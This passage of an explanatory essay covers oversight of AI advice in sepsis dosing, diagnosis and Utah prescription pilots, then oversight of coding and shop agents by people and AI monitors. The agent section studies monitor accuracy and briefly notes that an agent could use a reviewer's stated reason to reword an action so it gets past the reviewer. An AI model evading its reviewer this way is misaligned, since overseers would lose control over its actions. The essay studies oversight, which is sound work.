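| Normal skin | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
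| All patients | 21 of 50 (42%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The high dose lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for both kinds of patient. But the AI gets only the figures in the bottom row, so it would learn to recommend the low dose.

Komorowski's team found that patients were least likely to die when their doctors gave the doses the AI would have chosen. But this may be because doctors agreed with the AI more often about patients who were easier to treat. Few patients also received the AI's whole course of treatment. If a doctor and the AI choose the same combination of doses 60% of the time, they will agree through all 18 blocks of a three-day stay for 0.6¹⁸, or about 0.01%, of patients. That is fewer than two of the 17,083. Statisticians can use partial matches, but the results then depend heavily on a small number of patients.

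A randomized trial would avoid both problems. It would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. As with the arrhythmia drugs, a doctor could not judge the advice from experience alone.

### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran's team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested how the system's advice affects prescribing. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each, the first four for practice. The doctors saw only the medical data for some patients. For others, they also saw what other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

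| Added information | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, and adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient with or without an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses did not change prescriptions by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't prove that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the AI recommended different doses from those the colleagues had given.

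The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This showed why the AI had put the patient in that group, but gave no reason to think the recommended dose would help the group's members. A doctor could have confirmed all five without learning anything about the patient's chances.

Some of the doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma for designers. An AI is most useful when it finds patterns doctors have missed, but an honest explanation of such a pattern will often look implausible to them. A designer who wants doctors to follow the advice therefore has a reason to replace the honest explanation with a more familiar one.

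Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital can't judge an explanation's effect by asking its staff how useful they find it. Experience and attitudes to AI did not predict how closely doctors followed the advice either, apart from a very weak link between experience and vasopressor doses.

Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced the prescriptions but not whether it made them better or worse.

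### Following part of the advice

A doctor can also accept only part of a proposal. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians an AI's recommendations for real sepsis cases. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and others trusted it, but clinicians often chose which parts to follow, reject or put off. The researchers call this negotiation. For instance, a doctor might start the vasopressor at once but wait for the next blood test before giving the fluid.

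Negotiation is sensible, but it makes the AI harder to evaluate. If a patient dies after receiving the recommended vasopressor but a different amount of fluid, the death is not a fair test of either the AI's plan or the doctor's. To learn from outcomes, developers would need to record exactly what the doctor changed.

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can improve on poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 past patients. The AI did better than the original doctors overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians AI advice on six complex decisions. Those who saw a plain recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the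 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman's team think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. Neither comparison shows how the physicians would have done without advice. The researchers also set the standard for "optimal" themselves, since no patient's survival depended on these choices.

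*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis displays, describes a less prescriptive form of advice, a display that summarizes how often earlier clinicians took each action in similar cases. The display includes no data on what happened to those patients, so a doctor can learn from it which actions are common but not whether they work.

### Stopping a dangerous dose

Doctors are fairly good at catching an AI's most extreme mistakes. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing recommendations on a screen. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerously high or low.

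The physicians said they would stop the AI from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doses for which they asked for a senior opinion instead. When the nurse followed a script to talk them out of their decisions, they changed their minds only 5% of the time.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe doses. A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, and the share in a working system should be far smaller. If it were 2%, the physicians would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones out of every 1,000. Stopping a safe dose does little harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, but it loses any advantage the AI's dose had.

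Physicians could recognize these unsafe doses without predicting whether the patient would survive, because the doses were far outside normal practice. A moderately wrong dose, such as the AI in the mottled-skin example would recommend, would not stand out in this way. Software can also catch extreme doses. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four hazards in sepsis treatment, such as sudden large changes in vasopressor dose, and retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for unsafe choices.

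The explanations seem to have contributed little to the physicians' success. Nineteen of the 38 wore glasses that tracked where they looked, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*. The physicians' eyes settled on the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. The screen offered four explanations:

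- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality it predicted
- the five most important measurements
- the three past patients who had most influenced the advice

Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but nineteen people are too few to confirm the difference. Physicians rated the explanation that showed past patients the least useful, although they looked at it more than at any other, relative to its size on the screen. They didn't go back to the monitor or the chart to investigate why a dose might be unsafe. They may not have needed to, since they had already examined the patient and chosen their own dose.

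### Explanations of biased advice

Diagnosis makes it easier to measure whether an explanation protects doctors from a bad AI, because researchers know the right answer. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw AI predictions, some of them from a model given a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas the prediction was based on.

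| | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 |
| Accurate AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy much more than the accurate model raised it. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could easily be due to chance. The overlays for the biased model often marked parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not act on this warning sign.

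Nagendran's team cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad advice about antidepressants. In the other, an explanation made people follow an AI more closely, whether the explanation was good or poor. A study of 50 family doctors also found that only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both partners where people were better than the AI, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it. That fits the 2026 sepsis experiment, where physicians improved on an AI that was weak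 in complex cases. It also suggests that people are less likely to improve on an AI that is usually better than they are.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce it. People solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit, and some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. In hard mazes, those who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, since checking whether the route crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanation didn't help because people could check the answer just as quickly without it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

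Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued the same year that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. This explains many of the results. A radiologist can check a suspected tumour that an AI has circled by looking at that part of the scan, but a doctor who is told that a dose should cut this patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points has nothing to inspect to check the claim.

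A simple calculation shows how much an explanation should count. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (share of good proposals with a convincing explanation / share of bad proposals with one)

Suppose 80% of an AI's proposals are good, so the odds that any one proposal is good are 4 to 1. If 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones come with a convincing explanation, such an explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If 90% of bad proposals come with one too, the doctor should still be only 80% sure that the proposal is good, however persuasive the explanation is. In the maze, a bad route usually looks bad, but the explanations of sepsis doses would have looked much the same whether or not the records had misled the AI.

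Many explanations mix claims a doctor can check now with forecasts. An AI might recommend less fluid because the patient's lungs are already filling up and because similar patients survive more often with less. The doctor can check the first reason by listening to the chest. The second is a forecast, and confirming the first makes it sound more credible than it may be. A display could separate the two and show, for each forecast, the trial or records behind it and how often similar forecasts have been right.

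The order in which doctors see information may matter as much as the explanation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before the AI's answer appeared, though people liked these designs least. The physicians in Festor's simulated ward also had to choose a dose before seeing the AI's, which may be one reason they stopped so many unsafe doses.

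### Language models as advisers

A language model can explain any recommendation fluently and answer questions about it. In a randomized trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 physicians worked through written cases about managing patients' care. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so the trial found no sign that the physicians' judgement added anything to the model's. Experts had decided in advance what counted as a good answer, so the scores did not measure patient outcomes.

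The same year, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, but those given the errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given only unaltered advice. This gap overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because part of it reflects the good advice that the first group missed.

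In the trial closest to real practice, an AI checked clinicians' work rather than the other way round. At 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, an OpenAI language model reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes, which they could correct or ignore. Robert Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this help. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, but patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better afterwards. Most people with minor illnesses recover anyway, so even a real improvement in treatment may hardly show in such reports.

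All three trials used models from 2023 or 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so their recommendations should be more worth following. Their remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, because a doctor who has accepted a hundred good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah is testing when physicians can stop checking every decision. It started on 5 October 2026, runs for a year and covers only creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve each of the 100 patients' prescriptions in the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks. In the second stage, which lasts at least eight weeks, a physician reviews prescriptions afterwards.

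Accounts of the third stage differ. ABC News, citing the company, describes a monthly review of 10% of prescriptions, while Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe a weekly sample. The difference could matter. Under the monthly review, if the AI writes 100 prescriptions a month and 2% are wrong, the ten reviewed have only an 18% chance of including a wrong one. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect, so the sample is mainly needed to catch mistakes that patients don't notice.

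To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Most patients' results will not be known by then. British guidelines recommend reviewing an acne treatment after 12 weeks. If the first stage takes four weeks and patients join at a steady rate, the average patient will have used the treatment for two weeks when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. The third stage could begin on 28 December, 12 weeks after the launch, when only patients who started on the first day will be due for review.

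The state will receive some information about outcomes. Patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving see a clinician. The company also reports monthly on "any outcomes they've observed", according to the director of Utah's AI office in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These reports should show if a cream burns people's skin, but they will be less useful for measuring benefit, because acne comes and goes and the pilot seems to have no comparison group. Even meeting the target of no serious adverse events would prove little at first, since seeing none among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

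Accepting these gaps is reasonable for acne treatment. Physicians who approve the standard creams can rely on decades of trials showing what they do, and patients can stop using a cream that doesn't work. Antibiotic creams may be an exception, if the AI is allowed to prescribe them, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. That effect is indirect and delayed, so patients wouldn't report it at a weekly check-in.

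Utah uses similar tests for drugs with more serious effects. The Utah Department of Commerce requires an AI from the company Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. For a renewal pilot run by another company, Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office explains that it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. Physicians still had to authorize every request at the time of the report.

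The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it about the Doctronic agreement. It warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A physician who approves renewals from the same records as the AI could also miss that the treatment is outdated or inferior, and would then agree with the AI.

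Agreement shows whether an AI can replace a physician's judgement, but not whether that judgement is right. The state can't learn much from the disagreements either, because with 95% agreement, 500 acne patients would produce only about 25 cases in which the AI and the physician chose differently. Even if the state randomly assigned half of those patients to each choice, it could detect only a very large difference in how well their skin cleared. An AI that chose a more effective cream than physicians did for one patient in ten would also fail the test, because it would agree with them only 90% of the time.

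## Approving the steps of software agents

Developers can sometimes test both approving and rejecting a software agent's command, whereas a physician who disagrees with an AI about an acne cream can't treat the same patient both ways. The effects of a command usually appear within minutes or hours. If developers have saved the state of the system, they can restore it, make the opposite decision and let the agent continue. They can then score the approval by the difference between the two outcomes.

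### How an agent asks for permission

The language model in a coding agent writes commands, and the program around it controls whether they run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that program was originally set to pause before every command or file change until the user approved it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

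The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more informative study by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an AI classifier caught 89%. Anthropic makes the classifier, and testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Even so, users would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

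Many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 the company made a classifier the default on most of its plans. The classifier checks actions before they run and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting large numbers of files.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar AI reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The reviewer sends its reason back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job without involving the user. The user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. But an agent could also use the reason to find a version of the same action that gets past the reviewer.

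### Six defects that passed the checks

A reviewer can often recognize a dangerous command from its wording, but finished work that looks right is harder to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks of the kind a gym's booking system might need. A coding agent wrote the program for each task, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

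The agent's program was correct in two of the six tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the program, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

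| What the program should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags, ignoring capital letters | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a member's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
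| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class onwards | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.1 for the back-to-back classes, which one in twelve participants got right, and 4.5 for the charges, which nine in twelve got right.

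In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work. In five they tested for a plausible problem that the program didn't have. To expose the billing defect, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have seemed just as careful but would not have revealed the defect.

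In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect. They overlooked what it meant in five of these and failed to fix the problem in four, so the main difficulty was choosing the right test.

More time might have helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the difference is due to the extra work that finding a defect creates. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

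After three tasks, participants learned how their programs had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, while their confidence hardly changed. Quick feedback may have taught them to choose better tests. It may also have taught them to expect traps, as one participant said, and that suspicion would fade in a job where defects are rare. The results offer weak evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between, and the second figure comes from six people.

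These overseers had a large advantage over a doctor choosing a dose or a board approving a loan, because they could run the program and see what it did. Slow outcomes therefore can't explain their mistakes. But the tasks were short and nothing was at stake, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if it had mattered.

### Scoring a decision by replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models as supervisors of other AI agents. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and corrected stock records. A typical task was to pay a customer the compensation due for late deliveries. The agent had to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and notice a memo that changed the promised delivery dates because of a strike.

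The score for changing one of the agent's actions is

share of successes after replacing the action − share of successes after replaying the original action

To calculate the score, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state before the agent's action, put in the replacement and let the same agent finish the task five times. They did the same with the original action and subtracted the result, because agents sometimes succeed on another try. When the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agents went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. The subtraction keeps a supervisor from getting credit for that luck, so the score is the decision's treatment effect, measured on the same case.

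In one run, the agent paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. When several models rewrote the email, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five after its own email, so the rewrites scored +80 points. Another model changed the refund just before the email, although that refund was already correct. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five after the original refund, so this change scored −60 points.

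The live test used 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, about 17 times a run, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Each intervention deducted 5 points, so needless interruptions lowered the net score.

| Supervisor | Repair after seeing the whole failed run | Effect of live intervention on failing runs | Good runs interrupted | Net live score |
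|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors rarely had trouble seeing that something was wrong, and each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. They differed in how much their interventions helped, which depended on choosing the right action at the right moment.

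GPT-6.1 Sol shows this most clearly. When it saw a whole run and knew that the run had failed, it was one of the better models at finding a correction. When it supervised the same runs live, its interventions helped 14.5 points less. Most of them made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, and they came on average about a third of the way through the run. The agent still had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant gap, so skill at explaining failures may often carry over to preventing them. But a company that chose a supervisor by how well it explained failures could have picked Sol, which came last in the live test.

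DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well as a supervisor even though it had also been the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs. This is surprising because Vivalt gained little by asking the same model for a second forecast. Perhaps asking the same model again helps more when it has a specific refund to compare with a written policy. DeepSeek also wrote more reasoning at each checkpoint than any other supervisor.

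The scores would be lower in ordinary use, because 71% of these runs were heading for failure. If only 5% were, and the only effect of interrupting a good run was to lose the 5 points, Gemini's net score would fall to about +1.7. GPT-6 Luna, which interrupted a third of the good runs, would score about −0.1, so the company would do slightly better without it. These figures are rough because 25 good runs are too few to measure a false alarm rate well.

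The agents in this experiment also made honest mistakes. None tried to hide a wrong refund or mislead the supervisor, so the results don't show how well the same models would stop a deceptive agent.

### Steps without a conclusion

A supervisor that reviews a step before it happens can't judge it by the final result. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how much AI monitors rely on final results. Eight models looked for mistakes in 237 solutions to hard physics problems. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

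| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, without the later steps or conclusion | 0.614 |
| The whole solution | 0.637 |
| The whole solution and the correct answer | 0.796 |

The monitors did worst when they saw the steps without a conclusion, though only slightly worse than when they saw the whole solution. Hiding the conclusion may be only part of the reason, because a monitor that judges each step separately also has more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 2% chance of a false alarm at each of 17 checkpoints, it would interrupt 29% of good runs. One weak monitor flagged about 82% of the sound solutions in this way, while the strongest flagged about 3%.

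Giving monitors the correct answer helped mainly because they could compare it with the solution's answer. When a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, having the correct answer did not detectably help monitors find the fault. An overseer approving an action in advance has no correct answer to check it against, so tests that supply one will overstate how well a monitor would do that job.

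False reassurance often led monitors to approve solutions in which they had already found a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the monitors that wrong answers were correct. In 177 cases, the monitor had earlier found the exact first mistake without help. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases after the false confirmation. Seeing checks pass may have had a similar effect on the people in Dissanayake's study. A supervisor should therefore learn which requirements the tests covered, as well as whether the program passed.

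### Asking only before irreversible steps

If people can't review every step carefully, a designer can ask them to review fewer. Singapore's government guidance on AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits that the user has set. The blog tianpan.co (2025), summarizing data from Anthropic, reports that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to people outside the organization as an example. If an agent stopped only for irreversible actions, it would ask for approval about four times in 500 actions, and a person could give each request proper attention.

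Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving every step. In the same data, they let the agent work without approval about twice as often as new users did, but their interruption rate also rose, from 5% to 9%. It is unclear whether they interrupted at the right moments.

The rule is weak because people can reverse a mistake only if they notice it. A programmer could have corrected each of the six silent defects in seconds. A program that ignores refunds does no harm until the gym uses it to charge its members. If the agent asks only before irreversible steps, it may first ask for approval when it is ready to send the bills. By then the defect is a small part of a large program, and the person approving the bills has little reason to look for it. Someone who reviews one action at a time can also miss a harmful combination, such as opening a private file and later posting a summary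 of it.

So the person who receives one of the four requests also needs to know about the earlier decisions that led to it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors that pick out the decisions a user should check and the evidence for them. Organizing the record of the agent's work by activity usually improved the results. But on 100 real coding sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, so a user who read only the monitor's selection would still miss important decisions.

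Reviewers can also save attention by checking related changes together once the agent has finished a unit of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this, along with planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Planted errors would at least show an organization when its approvals had become automatic. But if visible failures make people alert only briefly, as they appeared to in Dissanayake's study, an occasional planted error won't keep them alert for long.

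AI supervisors don't get tired, and the evidence for using them is fairly good when they can compare an action with a written rule. They can check every irreversible step and refer the doubtful ones to a person. The person should get the reasons and evidence in a form they can verify, as the experiments with doctors suggest. These studies haven't tested whether people would make better decisions with such a supervisor than the supervisor makes alone.

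Undo can fix mistakes that no one foresaw. One proposal is to group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse a whole group at once. This works well for files and settings, but it becomes less useful the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because other people and programs start to rely on the result.

### When the effects leave the software

If an agent emails 10,000 customers to offer them compensation for late deliveries, the company can't undo it. It can send a correction, but some customers will already have spent the money or complained about the amount. It can't replay the decision either, because restoring a saved copy of its computer system wouldn't change what customers have already read or done.

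A person or an AI supervisor can still check the amounts against the policy and stop the email before it goes out. The results from the simulated shop are reasonable evidence that an AI would check the amounts well. The company can also run the mailing program in an isolated copy of its system first, which would reveal a defect like the missing refunds if someone chose the right test.

None of these checks shows whether the compensation will persuade customers to stay. A supervisor that is good at catching wrong refunds may be no better than anyone else at predicting how customers will behave over the following months. The company could first offer the compensation to 500 customers chosen at random and compare them with the rest. This would limit the damage if the offer is a mistake. It would also measure the effect that a replay would have measured, though only as an average and after a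 wait.

A trial like this isn't possible for an action that happens only once, such as sending a letter to a regulator or selling a building. Asking for permission is still worthwhile because it gives the approver a last chance to refuse. But the approver has to rely on foresight, which neither replayed refunds nor planted errors can test.
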